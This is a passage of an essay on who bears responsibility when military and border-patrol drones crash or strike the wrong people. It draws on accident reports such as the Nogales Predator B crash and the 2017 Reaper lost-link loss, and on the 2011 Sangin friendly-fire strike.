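In *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, Wing Commander Guy Edwards of the Royal Air Force quotes the top level of the scale, level 10, at which the computer acts while "ignoring the human". He concludes that no armed force would want such a system, because commanders don't want weapons they cannot control. But a Reaper that loses its link arguably jumps to level 10. It ignores the crew because their commands no longer reach it, and it follows waypoints that a person entered earlier. The scale doesn't account for that person's earlier decision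 because it only records who is in control at a given moment.

### The Defense Science Board's objection

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US defence secretary, told the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. The Board saw some value in Sheridan's scale as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a particular moment. It objected that the armed services had treated the scale as a series of steps towards greater autonomy, and had spent a good deal of time and money arguing over the levels.

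The Board thought this was a mistake because a mission consists of many functions, and a person may control some while software handles others. A drone can therefore be at several levels at once, and the mix changes between take-off, cruise and landing. A designer who aims for "level 7" may also focus on what the computer can do and neglect the screens and tools that people need to supervise it. The resulting system is brittle, meaning that it works in expected conditions but needs extra staff when something unusual happens.

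The Board wanted designers to state explicitly which tasks go to the computer and which to a person, for each phase of the mission and each level of decision-maker, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. It also wanted them to state the trade-offs. For example, a plan that is very efficient in familiar conditions may be hard to revise in unfamiliar ones. The Board warned that when designers make such trade-offs without noticing, one result is accidents that people blame on "human error".

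This objection to using levels as targets is persuasive, but it is weaker against the four-function version, which already lets one machine have several levels. Much like the Board, anyone trying to work out who is answerable for a flight would want a list of tasks with a name beside each.

The Board was less convincing when it tried to calm fears about autonomy. It wrote that humans supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", and that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. That is true, but a supervisor who cannot contact the aircraft for two hours provides little useful supervision. The Board had some reason to be reassuring, because the Pentagon had asked it to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively".

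### What happens when the link fails

On 6 May 2017, a Reaper returning from a mission in the US Central Command area lost its link near the airfield and flew away until it ran out of fuel. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into the loss gives enough detail to trace the decisions behind that route.

A Reaper's uplink carries the crew's commands, and its downlink brings back pictures and readings. If the uplink fails, the aircraft flies its "emergency mission", the last set of waypoints it received.

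- 20:03. A launch crew takes control from the mission crew. The pilot is new to the base, and an instructor is supervising.
- 20:04. The pilot sends the launch crew's own emergency mission and announces that it has gone. A message that it is transmitting flashes up on one of the pilot's screens. The aircraft never receives it.
- 20:05. The pilot turns off the aircraft's satellite modem. The checklist allows this but does not require it until after landing. Launch crews commonly did it early so that the mission crew could get on with something else.
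- 20:13. The pilot lowers the altitude in the emergency mission to 5,000 feet. This change needs a fresh transmission to take effect, and investigators found no sign of one.
- 20:20. The pilot sets waypoint one as the starting point and tells the others that the emergency mission is "good".
- 20:25. A Reaper on the ground is transmitting at high power, and its signal drowns out the downlink. The crew can no longer see what their aircraft is doing. About a minute later they cut the uplink, as the emergency procedure requires, so that the aircraft will fly its emergency mission.

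The aircraft headed for waypoint one, but it used the mission crew's list, where that point was far back in the mission area. On the way home, the mission crew had kept moving the starting point forward without deleting the waypoints behind it, which was common practice. The early part of their route kept the aircraft's transmitters to the launch station off, so the launch crew could not get a picture back. A mission crew tried to recover the aircraft by satellite but found that its modem was off.

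Radar and another Reaper's camera followed the aircraft as it flew away. Its route was longer than its fuel would allow, and it crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed.

Nobody chose that outcome, but people had made every decision that led to it.

The launch pilot should have sent the emergency mission again after editing it. Not doing so was an error, though an understandable one, because the pilot had already sent it once and seen the message. The mission crew left the old waypoints in. Both crews could have prevented the crash with a few clicks.

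**The mission planner.** Someone had built the launch crew's emergency mission in advance and stored it in the ground station. Its route would have kept the aircraft near the airfield. In other accidents, the plan was at fault. In June 2018, a Global Hawk flying to the Middle East lost its engine after about twelve hours and came down in the sea near Spain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Oil Leak, Improper Mission Planning Caused 2018 RQ-4 Crash* reports that investigators blamed a cracked oil line and poor planning of diversion airfields along the route.

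**The software designer.** The only confirmation that the emergency mission was being sent was a message that appeared briefly on one screen. The message was wrong, or at least easy to misread, because transmitting a route doesn't prove that the aircraft has received it. The program also flew a route that the aircraft didn't have enough fuel to complete. In a similar example from Cantwell, a drone programmed to circle for three hours and then go home, but with only two hours of fuel left, will circle until it crashes.

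The Air Force wrote the checklists, which did not require the pilot to look for the message, and it had let both crews' shortcuts become normal. Investigators listed the failure to send the route as a cause and the two shortcuts as contributing factors. If readers use that ranking to assign blame, it seems a little hard on a newcomer who was doing what everyone else did, and the Air Force had more time than anyone to think about the problem.

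An agency can approve a drone's automated routes with very little scrutiny. After a drone crashed near Nogales in 2006, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, examined the border agency's lost-link routes. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) found that a contractor had drawn up the routes and the agency had accepted them as proposed. The agency had no standard method for keeping them away from populated areas. If the link never came back, the drone could not land, so it would fly in a loop until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along it. The pilots did not know which way the aircraft would turn first. The agency later changed some of the routes without telling air traffic controllers, who would have had to keep other aircraft out of the way.

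It would be unfair to hold those pilots responsible for the shape of a route that nobody had explained to them. They were in charge of one setting, the altitude, which they were supposed to raise as the aircraft moved into new areas. One pilot set it at the start and left it, not realising that the drone could then descend out of its reserved airspace. Perhaps the pilot should have asked, but the agency should have made sure the pilot knew about this risk.

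A crew also makes a decision when it leaves a program running. In the September 2023 Reaper crash, the pilot set the aircraft to circle near an American vessel after an electrical fault, although it still had power to fly home. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, investigators found that the crew could have saved it by setting an emergency mission back to the launch crew at any point before the battery ran out and the satellite link was lost. They didn't, and the Reaper circled for more than two hours before it came down.

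Cantwell's pilots sometimes prefer the program to take over quickly. The RQ-4D has several backup links, and when the main one fails, the aircraft may spend time trying the others while it flies at 350 knots on the pilot's last instruction. It may need more than five miles to turn, so near a hostile border it could cross into the other country. To prevent this, the pilot can switch off the backup links in advance. If the main link then fails, the aircraft immediately begins its lost-link program and turns away from the border. The pilot gives up some chance of regaining control in order to know what the aircraft will do, and is clearly responsible for that choice.

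### Must the person on the ground be a pilot?

The US Army and Air Force long divided flying between crew and automation differently, on almost the same aircraft. The Army's MQ-1C Gray Eagle is so similar to the Air Force's Predator that a lay person could hardly tell them apart, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Officers flew the Predator with stick and throttle, while enlisted soldiers operate the Gray Eagle, which takes off and lands automatically and goes where the operator directs it. According to the article, these operators are not really "pilots", and military culture is to blame for the resistance to such automation.

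The Air Force's position is somewhat circular. It needed people who could land Predators by hand because it kept landing them by hand. In 2012 the Defense Science Board listed automatic take-off and landing among the proven technologies that the services were not using enough.

Klein treated the Reaper and Predator differently from the Global Hawk partly because they are flown with a stick and partly because they carry weapons. Weapons justify careful selection and training, but they don't show that the operator must be a pilot, since the Gray Eagle, whose operators need not be pilots, also carries Hellfire missiles. Cantwell's list of things the software does not track is a better argument for pilots, because judging fuel, weather and airspace is ordinary pilot's work, with or without a stick.

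But being a pilot does not guarantee knowledge of the program. The crews at Grand Forks and in May 2017 both had an instructor pilot with them. At Kanoya, skill at landing by hand did not help a crew who failed to recognise the lost-link program. It would make sense to test operators on what the aircraft will do when they can't control it, and to worry less about whether to call them pilots. If a service lets someone operate the aircraft without that knowledge, the operator has a fairly good excuse, and the service is responsible for the training.

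Accident figures do not show whether officers fly drones better than enlisted soldiers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Cockpit, Mental Overhaul*, Mica Endsley, then the Air Force's outgoing chief scientist, partly blamed the drones' high accident rate on Predator and Reaper control stations "designed by engineers for engineers". But the comparison there is with crewed aircraft rather than with drones flown by enlisted soldiers. Even a direct comparison of Predator and Gray Eagle crashes would not isolate the effect of the operators, because the Air Force and Army also used different landing software. If the Army had fewer landing accidents, the software might be the whole reason.

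The Air Force and the Army have since moved closer together. By 2017 the Air Force was preparing to replace some of its Global Hawk pilots with enlisted airmen, which would free those pilots for short-staffed Predator and Reaper units. Its move to automatic Reaper take-offs and landings also weakens the argument that the aircraft needs a pilot because it is flown by hand. The Army never assumed that any soldier could fly the Gray Eagle. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, notes that the Army gave its aviation branch responsibility for such drones because they were expensive and complex, and needed specialised launch crews and coordination with other aircraft. The institute now wants the Army to reconsider which part of the service its experts on autonomous systems should belong to.

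### Can people still answer for software they cannot predict?

The disagreement between the two services is consistent with the work of Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson, who study the ethics of technology. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, Noorman (2013) argues that people settle who is responsible for a robot's behaviour by negotiating what the technology should do, what responsibility means and who should have it. Noorman calls the resulting arrangements "responsibility practices", and uses the arrival of drones in the US armed forces as the main example.

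*Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* (Johnson and Noorman, 2014) treats autonomy as a high degree of automation. People decide which tasks to give the machine and set the limits within which it works, and responsibility rests on that distribution of tasks. The paper concedes that people may at first seem not to be answerable for what an autonomous robot does, but it argues that they remain responsible, however capable the machine becomes, unless they agree to give up that responsibility.

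The border agency's drones fit this account well. Before the Nogales crash, a contractor drew the lost-link routes, the agency accepted them, and the pilots flew without knowing exactly what the routes contained. Afterwards the NTSB recommended that the agency review how it designed the routes and train its pilots in what the aircraft would do on them. The NTSB was proposing a new division of responsibility, which did not require changing the software.

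Negotiation may only show who will get the blame, and the strongest party may negotiate best. An agency and its contractor could agree that pilots must know the lost-link route, then never explain the route to them. The pilots would be responsible under the agreement but wouldn't deserve the blame. Noorman and Johnson's account therefore needs a standard for criticising bad agreements. The ordinary conditions of influence, knowledge and freedom to act otherwise are a sensible place to start.

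Kerasidou, Büscher and Liegl (2015), in *Don't Drone?*, object to drawing such a firm line between people and machines. They discuss a European commissioner's promise that "somebody, somewhere" would always have a hand on the joystick of a civil drone, and point out that some functions have to be automatic for the drone to be safe. They would rather see agency and responsibility as spread across people and equipment. This is a fair description of how a drone flies, since neither the crew nor the software could manage alone, but it is less helpful after a crash. The lost-link program played a large part in the events of May 2017, but a program cannot answer an inquiry's questions or improve in response to blame, so people still have to answer for what happened.

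It is harder to assign a decision to the crew or the automation when software does something its designers did not expect, as already happens when equipment breaks. In 2016 a Predator's computer memory began to fail in flight, and according to the U.S. Air Force, the fault probably corrupted the emergency mission. The aircraft lost its link and flew towards a waypoint and altitude that nobody had planned, descending gradually until it hit the ground. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) reports that another Predator lost its satellite link over south-eastern Turkey in August 2017 and did not attempt its emergency mission. The same year, a Global Hawk over California dived at full throttle and broke up. *False Navigation Data Caused Global Hawk to Nosedive, Break Apart* (2018) attributes this to a faulty navigation unit.

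Nobody chose those flight paths, so nobody was responsible for choosing them. People were still responsible for maintaining the equipment and for deciding how many backups it needed and which towns it could fly over, given that backups sometimes fail. Noorman and Johnson's argument applies quite easily to these cases, because the designers knew what the software was supposed to do and an investigator could compare that with what it did.

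That comparison may not be possible with software that learns, or with several programs that interact. Edwards likens interacting programs to a committee, whose output may be unpredictable even if each member has a narrow job. In C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), an American defence official asked how anyone would know "what's in the vehicle's mind". This may soon be a practical question for collaborative combat aircraft, jet drones that largely fly themselves on high-level orders.

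The Defense Science Board concluded that designers fix how independent the machine is. It based this on the economist Herbert Simon's principle that a program can use only the information, time and algorithms available to it. But designers can set these limits without knowing what the machine will do within them, just as the programmers of a chess computer fix all its rules and still can't predict its next move.

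Every legal move in chess is harmless, but a drone's designers would have to make sure that the moves they permit are tolerable. They could, for example, use a separate program that stops the learning software from flying the drone across a border or releasing a weapon without a human order. The people who set and approve such limits can reasonably answer for what the limits allow, even if they could not have predicted the particular manoeuvre. This seems to be the strongest form of Noorman and Johnson's argument, and it depends on somebody having tested whether the limits hold.

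It works less well if the drone stays within its limits and causes a harm that no reasonable test would have revealed. According to Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check*, Johnson expects existing systems of liability, insurance and public criticism to keep people responsible for such machines. Those systems can make somebody pay for the harm. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover's remark that a person who delegates responsibility still has it, which is a good rule for a commander's duties. Neither point shows that anyone deserves blame for something they could not have known, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

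However, not knowing what the software would do is an excuse only if the ignorance is genuine. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed the formal testing process because it was needed quickly for the wars. A service that skips the tests can't use that excuse, even if it had good reasons to hurry.

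## Who is blamed when a drone crashes?

The US Air Force normally investigates a serious drone accident twice. The first investigation, by a safety board, aims to prevent similar accidents, so the board can promise witnesses that their statements will stay confidential and won't be used to punish anyone. Most of its conclusions stay within the armed forces. An accident investigation board then takes the evidence that the safety board is allowed to share, gathers more, and writes a public report. The findings on Kanoya and on the August 2025 flight came from accident investigation boards.

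An accident board collects evidence that lawyers and commanders may later use, so a pilot has good reason to be less open with it than with a safety board. The two boards may therefore reach different conclusions about the same crash. Outsiders would rarely learn of the difference, because they see only one of the reports.

Three months after the August 2025 crash, the deputy commander of Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's fighters and Reapers, appointed the board to investigate it. According to the U.S. Air Force, the board consisted of a colonel as president, a legal adviser, a Reaper pilot, a maintenance specialist and a recorder. The president's background was in flying C-130 rescue aircraft, Task & Purpose noted. Only the president gives an opinion on the cause. The command that appoints a board also approves its report, so in effect it oversees an inquiry into its own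 aircraft, crews and contractors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the agencies it investigates.

### What counts as a cause

A board president has to establish the cause by "a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it more likely than not caused the crash. Criminal courts require a much higher standard of proof.

In practice, a cause is something without which the accident would not have happened. In December 2024, a Reaper flown from Missouri lost all thrust over the Mediterranean, and its crew had to put it down in the sea. The U.S. Air Force board found that a coupling had failed and disconnected the propeller from the engine. The board's president reasoned that "but for" this failure, the crew would not have had an emergency. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, thought a worn retaining ring had most likely caused the failure, since these rings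 had a history of wearing out. But nobody had recovered the wreck, and the president declined to draw that conclusion.

Boards also name "substantially contributing factors", which made the accident more likely or harder to escape but which the board's president does not consider its cause. The Victorville crash of January 2023, in which a contractor's crew cut the link to a Reaper just after it left the runway, shows how hard it can be to tell a cause from a contributing factor. Air Combat Command's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A Reaper crash* gives the cause as pilot error, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that investigators considered the decision to cut the link the primary cause. They listed three contributing factors: the pilot's failure to notice a warning sign on a gauge, and the sensor operator's missed speed call and late abort.

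The "but for" test can't explain that ranking. If the sensor operator had not called for an abort, the crew would presumably never have cut the link, so the late call passes the test too. Investigators had a better reason for choosing the link, because when they tried the same take-off in a simulator without cutting it, the aircraft hit the runway hard but stayed under control until it stopped. Still, a president choosing among several errors may be drawn to the last one before impact, and the pilot is usually the last person to make a decision.

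### What the accident figures show

Hobbs cites a 2006 study by Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, which found that some drones in the early 2000s had 30 to 300 times the accident rate of general aviation, which is mostly private and light commercial flying. The US Army reported 49.3 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for its drones, compared with 4.4 for its crewed aircraft, and admitted that it had probably missed some of the drone accidents. The border agency's Reapers had 53 accidents per 100,000 hours between 2006 and 2010, although that rate is based on relatively few flying hours.

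These rates are out of date, since the Air Force's Reapers were already crashing much less often by 2015. More recently, Air & Space Forces Magazine put the fleet's average at about 4.9 accidents a year in Class A, the most serious category. Accidents are also no longer the main cause of Reaper losses. Task & Purpose reported in August 2026 that about 40 had been lost since the start of 2025, most of them shot down.

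An accident rate does not show who was at fault. Hobbs, drawing on 2004 studies by Tvaryanas and by Williams, blames unreliable technology and designers who gave too little thought to the people using it. To learn more, investigators have to classify what went wrong in each accident. The Pentagon's scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has four levels: the acts of the people involved, the conditions they worked in, their supervision, and the wider organisation. Investigators can assign several codes to one accident.

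This makes it easy to misread a statistic about "human factors" as one about pilots' mistakes. The August 2025 board selected three codes as relevant, covering an automated system that creates a hazard, inadequate planning or briefing, and unclear or inadequate written guidance. None of these is about how the pilot flew. The first is mostly about design, but it counts as a human factor because bad design affects how people perform.

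The board did not explain how any of the three codes applied. It also wrote that it had no evidence planning was a factor, which is hard to reconcile with the second code. Someone counting codes would classify this accident under human factors, but the board president's opinion points to mechanical failure.

The causes that investigators named in seven recent Reaper crashes give a rough idea of how often they blame the crew.

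| Date of crash | What investigators blamed |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | The crew's decision to cut the link |
| August 2023 (Kanoya) | A broken radio link and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure |
| September 2023 | The pilot's errors after an electrical failure, made worse by a supervisor |
| November 2023 | An unexplained failure in the fuel control unit |
| February 2024 | Two errors by the pilot in handling the throttle |
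| December 2024 | A failed coupling between engine and propeller |
| August 2025 | A chafed wire in the fuel control unit |

Investigators blamed only equipment in three of the seven Reaper crashes. In two more, the equipment failed first and the crew then handled the failure badly. Seven crashes are too few for percentages, and there may have been others in the period. But these seven don't support the idea that investigators automatically blame the pilot.

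### The lever at Nogales

One of the most detailed public accounts of a drone crash is the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), which covers a patrol of the Mexican border rather than a military flight. A Predator B, the type that the Air Force calls the Reaper, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection owned the drone, but the pilot worked for its manufacturer, General Atomics. The brief describes what happened in the ground station.

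The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could fly from the second.

Each console had a "condition lever", which did different things depending on who was using it. For the pilot, pushing it forward opened the fuel valve, and putting it in the middle closed the valve, which stopped the engine. For the camera operator, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position locked the iris. Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, where it would shut down the engine if a pilot took over that console without moving it.

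The first console had failed to connect with the aircraft before take-off. A technician rang the manufacturer, whose support staff had not seen the problem before and suggested swapping the main processor cards between the two consoles. This seemed to work, and the drone took off nearly two hours late with both cards still in use.

The pilot began a second turn at the controls at 3 a.m. Soon after, the lower screen on the first console went blank, then came back with its data frozen. The technician told the pilot to switch consoles. The pilot called a former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp, and the technician repeated the advice. The Border Patrol agent got up from the second console and left the room.

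The checklist required a pilot in each seat and required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles before switching. The agency's procedures allowed the technician to stand in as the second pilot, but the technician was busy recording the fault. The pilot did not use the checklist and later told investigators about being in a "hurry".

- 03:32:57. Control passes to the second console. Its lever is in the middle, so the fuel valve closes.
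- 03:33:01. An engine warning appears on one of the pilot's screens. The alarm that goes with it has the same tone as every other alarm, and the technician takes it for a problem with the satellite link.
- Over the next two minutes, the pilot sees that the aircraft is losing height but does not know why. By the technician's account, the pilot thinks that the second console has frozen too. They decide to switch off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft will begin its lost-link program and climb to 15,000 feet.
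- 03:35:03. The data from the aircraft stops.

Without engine power, the drone could not climb. It had also begun shutting down electrical equipment to save its battery, including the backup satellite link, which its automatic ignition needed to work. The instructor came in shortly after the technician had turned off the transmitter, looked at the console and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions. By the time the instructor tried to regain contact, the drone was too low for the radio to reach it. It crashed at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house according to the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007). Nobody on the ground was hurt.

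The pilot had 519 hours on the smaller Predator A, which has no such lever to match, and 27 hours on the Predator B, 5 of them in training. There was no simulator, and NTSB investigators found no mention of switching consoles in the training records they received. Five training events listed on the pilot's form had not taken place, including both kinds of handover.

An Air Force official was supposed to approve the pilot's training before the agency let the pilot fly. Instead, an agency employee who was still learning that job gave verbal permission, on the condition that an instructor be in the room. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force official refused approval because the training was incomplete.

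The agency had plenty of warning about the consoles, which had frozen 16 times in just over four months without anyone finding out why. It kept almost no spare parts at the base and could not certify that the drone was airworthy, a requirement the FAA had temporarily waived, partly for national security reasons.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of the instructor. It named three contributing factors: the unresolved console failures, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the agency's inadequate supervision of the drone programme. It made 22 safety recommendations, 17 to the agency and 5 to the FAA. The first was to have General Atomics change the system so that nobody could shut down the engine by accident. Others called for distinct alarms, fixes for the console failures and a backup pilot nearby.

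### The same mistake in newer crashes

On 11 February 2024, eighteen years after the Nogales crash, a Reaper crashed in Africa because another lever was in the wrong position. After the launch crew began an automatic take-off, the pilot should have moved the throttle to full power, according to the board's findings as quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4231, Sunday 11 February 2024*. The pilot didn't move it, which had no effect while the software was flying, but when control passed to the pilot, the engine dropped to idle.

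The pilot made an emergency radio call before working out the problem, and pushed the throttle to full power one second before impact. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* values the lost aircraft at $25.8 million.

The board named two causes: failure to set the throttle and failure to realise in time why the aircraft was slowing down. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*, a simulator test showed that the pilot could probably have saved the aircraft by adding power within 18 seconds of taking control. The board thought it reasonable to expect this of a pilot. It also found that poor teamwork had distracted the crew during their checks before take-off. The magazine also reports that the squadron had a habit of switching the automation off early.

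The Kanoya crash happened in a similar way, when the link returned and a throttle lever set to idle took effect. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025), published almost two years after the crash, reports that the board attributed it to both the equipment and the crew. That seems fairer than the Africa board's decision to name only the pilot's errors.

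In all three crashes, a lever had no effect on the engine until control of the aircraft was transferred. This can mislead pilots, but designers could reduce the risk, for instance by making the software ignore a lever until the pilot has matched it to the aircraft's current setting. Neither Reaper board listed the arrangement of the controls as a cause. The NTSB had told the border agency to have it fixed, but did not send its recommendations to the Air Force.

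### The moral crumple zone

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the crumple zone at the front of a car protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

The first press coverage of the Nogales crash fits the idea well. FlightGlobal reported, from the NTSB's preliminary information, that operator error had caused the crash. It explained that the two consoles had almost identical controls, but still presented operator error as the main cause. By October 2007, when most readers had presumably stopped following the story, the NTSB's chairman was describing "a wide range of safety issues" in the announcement of the findings (NTSB, 2007).

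The final report fits less well. It lists the pilot's mistake first, but it also includes the manufacturer and the agency. The pilot also had considerable control at the critical moment. The autopilot had been holding the aircraft's height, speed and heading, so there was probably time to read a short checklist and move a lever. It seems right to give the pilot some of the blame. The people who put a barely trained pilot at that console, with no instructor in the room, deserve at least as much, because they had weeks to decide and the pilot had only minutes.

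The Africa crash is a better example of a moral crumple zone. Both causes are the pilot's errors, although the transfer of control was badly designed and the squadron had got used to making it early. The pilot could have saved the aircraft by pushing the throttle forward in time. But the simulator test showed only that the aircraft could recover. Judging the pilot would also require knowing how many other crews would have found the problem within 18 seconds if they weren't expecting it.

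After a Reaper crashed in 2015 because an engine bearing failed, investigators found that the crew had missed a rise in oil pressure. They then put other crews through the same conditions, and those crews missed it too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lack of Warning Signal Contributed to 2015 Reaper Crash* reports that the board attributed the oversight to the lack of an audible warning. Testing other crews is a good way to tell a careless crew from a bad display, and it would be worth doing whenever a board is about to blame a pilot for noticing something too late.

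The engine failures of December 2024 and August 2025 don't fit Elish's idea. In the first, the board found that human factors played no part. In the second, it praised the crew's initiative in trying an extra restart. But it did not criticise anyone else either, even though the facts it reported give some reason to.

General Atomics told the August 2025 board that it knew of other fuel control units in which a sensor wire had chafed. Honeywell, the engine's manufacturer, had once seen a wire in such a unit short-circuit and spark during a test. When Honeywell serviced this engine in April 2025, it fitted an overhauled fuel control unit because the old one's log card was missing. Honeywell's standard inspection did not include removing the unit's top cover, so an inspector would not have seen a damaged wire inside. The board's opinion on the cause mentions only the wire. Perhaps nobody deserved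 blame, since a company can't open every part at every inspection. But the companies didn't need a pilot to take the blame for them, because the board stopped looking for a cause once it found the broken part.

### The case for blaming the pilot

Elish's critics can point out that investigators often look well beyond the pilot. At Nogales they named the manufacturer and the agency, and in the 2015 crash they cited a missing alarm. They also sometimes find that someone else's mistake made the pilot more likely to fail. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Doomed Reaper* describes a crash on a Nevada training range in which contract technicians had set up the throttle incorrectly. A different pilot did the preflight inspection, skipped part of the checklist and missed the mistake. The "human error" in the headline involved several people and began before the pilot who flew the mission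 took over.

In other cases, both the machine and the operator are to blame. An earlier Predator lost both alternators over Afghanistan, and then all electrical power. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mechanical, Human Factors to Blame in Predator Mishap*, investigators found that the operator had misjudged the emergency and not fully carried out the proper procedures.

A clear rule that the pilot in command is responsible could also help prevent crashes. If everyone in a ground station is partly responsible for checking a lever, each may assume that someone else has done it. At Nogales, a technician was pressing the pilot to switch, the agent had walked out and an instructor was on the phone. A pilot who knew the switch was their responsibility might have told the technician to wait and then followed the checklist, which would have saved the aircraft.

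This is plausible but difficult to test, because almost all aviation already works this way, leaving little to compare it with. The argument also supports giving the pilot a clear duty before the flight more than it supports heavy blame afterwards. Blame can make flying more dangerous if it leads crews to keep quiet about their mistakes. The NTSB asked the FAA to require drone operators to report, within 30 days, every malfunction that affected safety, and people will be slower to file such reports if they expect to be punished for them. The Air Force's separate safety board is a sensible answer to this problem, because people can speak freely in one investigation while another preserves the evidence needed to hold them responsible.

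### How onlookers divide the blame

Accident boards have months to study a crash, with data logs and technical advisers, but most people judge one from a short news report. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public and professionals whom they would blame when an automated vehicle crashes. The studies described here cover road vehicles, mostly cars, not drones.

*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. The survey asked them to imagine a self-driving ambulance with a crew on board who do not have to touch the wheel or pedals, and to choose who would be most responsible for a crash. On a routine drive, 21 chose the crew, 8 chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 chose the fire department. On an emergency run, the numbers were 19,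 9 and 6.

Eighteen people chose the crew both times, and on average they gave it more than 80 per cent of the total responsibility. This looks very much like a moral crumple zone, except that the people assigning the blame belonged to the profession that would take it. Some of them wrote that the crew's responsibility came with the job. Another would refuse to use automated driving if drivers might have to answer for crashes that happened while the system was in control.

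Answers from one station should not carry much weight. The survey described no particular crash, so respondents could not weigh what the crew had known or could have done. It also always asked about routine driving first, which may have encouraged people to repeat that answer.

The earlier studies that Yamazoe and Yamaguchi summarise had more mixed results. Zhai and colleagues found that people held humans less responsible as a car became more automated, partly because they thought the humans had less control. Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous car caused a crash than when a human driver did. But other researchers found that people still assigned some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee that harm was possible.

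The car studies can't show whether onlookers judge drones in the same way. If they do, they will blame a Reaper pilot with a joystick more than a Global Hawk pilot with a mouse. A drone pilot is a trained professional under military discipline, so people might blame the pilot more than they would a car passenger. The pilot is also on the ground, and people may be less forgiving of someone who was never in danger.

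Manufacturers of the most automated military aircraft may have to accept the blame for a crash themselves. In April 2026 a YFQ-42, a prototype collaborative combat aircraft, crashed during its test programme. It was made by General Atomics, whose condition lever had shut off the fuel at Nogales twenty years earlier. This time the company's president, David Alexander, attributed the crash to a fault in a newly designed autopilot, in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

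## Who is responsible for a strike when the crew is one part of a chain?

When a drone strike kills the wrong people, the cause is usually a mistake about who was on the ground, rather than a faulty aircraft or a stray missile. The pilot is rarely the only person who made that mistake.

### Twenty-nine minutes at Sangin

On the morning of 6 April 2011, Taliban fighters ambushed a US Marine patrol on a heavily mined road in the Sangin valley in southern Afghanistan. A Predator drone was soon overhead, and its missile killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith, a Marine, and Benjamin Rast, a Navy medic. This was the first known case of friendly-fire deaths from a drone, according to *Two U.S. Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Drone Strike* (Khan, 2011).

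The people who took part in the strike were in five places. The pilot and sensor operator were in Nevada. A video analyst in Indiana watched the same video and typed reports to a mission intelligence coordinator in California, who decided what to pass on to the crew. The Marines who would order the strike were at a patrol base 12 miles from the fighting, and Lieutenant Christopher Huff was on the road with the patrol. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reconstructs the strike, mostly from the Pentagon's 381-page report.

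- 8:20. The patrol reports gunfire and the base asks for air support. Huff says that all the Marines are on the road or within 50 yards of it. Some are more than 200 yards away, because walls and ditches blocked the route they were meant to take.
- 8:41. The pilot sees three figures lying in a poppy field and at first thinks they might be animals. Then the pilot sees muzzle flashes and reports them. Thirty-one seconds later, the base orders the crew to get ready to fire if someone can confirm that the shooters are hostile.
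- The analyst types that the three are friendly, takes it back, and settles on being unable to tell. But the analyst is certain that they are shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. The coordinator and a trainee in California think the shots are going east. The trainee asks the analyst to check again and does not tell the crew.
- A captain at the base tells Huff that the drone is ready to strike near "Building 58", if that is still a good target.
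- 8:49. A gunnery sergeant authorises the strike, using the captain's call sign. Huff hears the order and warns the squad to get down.
- With the missile on its way, a corporal in the squad finds Building 58 on the map and shouts that it is the wrong building.

The analyst could not hear the radio traffic that would have shown a strike was imminent. The pilot did not know that the analyst had doubts. The pilot later replayed the video, saw that the flashes pointed away from the road, and could not explain having seen "exactly the opposite" at the time.

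Colonel Randy Newman, who led the investigation, put much of the blame on Huff for losing track of the squad and not calling off the strike. Newman also criticised two sergeants for inaccurate radio reports and thought the analysts should have pressed their doubts harder. The analysts replied that they had been trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or signs of a war crime. Newman attributed the deaths to "miscommunications" and found nobody "culpably negligent or derelict in their duties". The newspaper reported no penalties. In its copy of the report, censors had blacked out every name except those of the two dead men and, in one place, Huff's.

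Huff's mistake was serious, because the base and the crew relied on the patrol to report its own location. But Huff was 24 and on a first combat tour. The battalion in charge had also made the analyst's warning less likely to get through, because it had recently changed its procedures to prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from analysts.

### Who can stop a strike

The details vary with the mission, but the usual division of work looks something like this.

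| Person | What they know | What they decide | How they can stop a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The video, the aircraft, and whatever arrives by radio or chat | Whether to fire once cleared | Refuse to fire |
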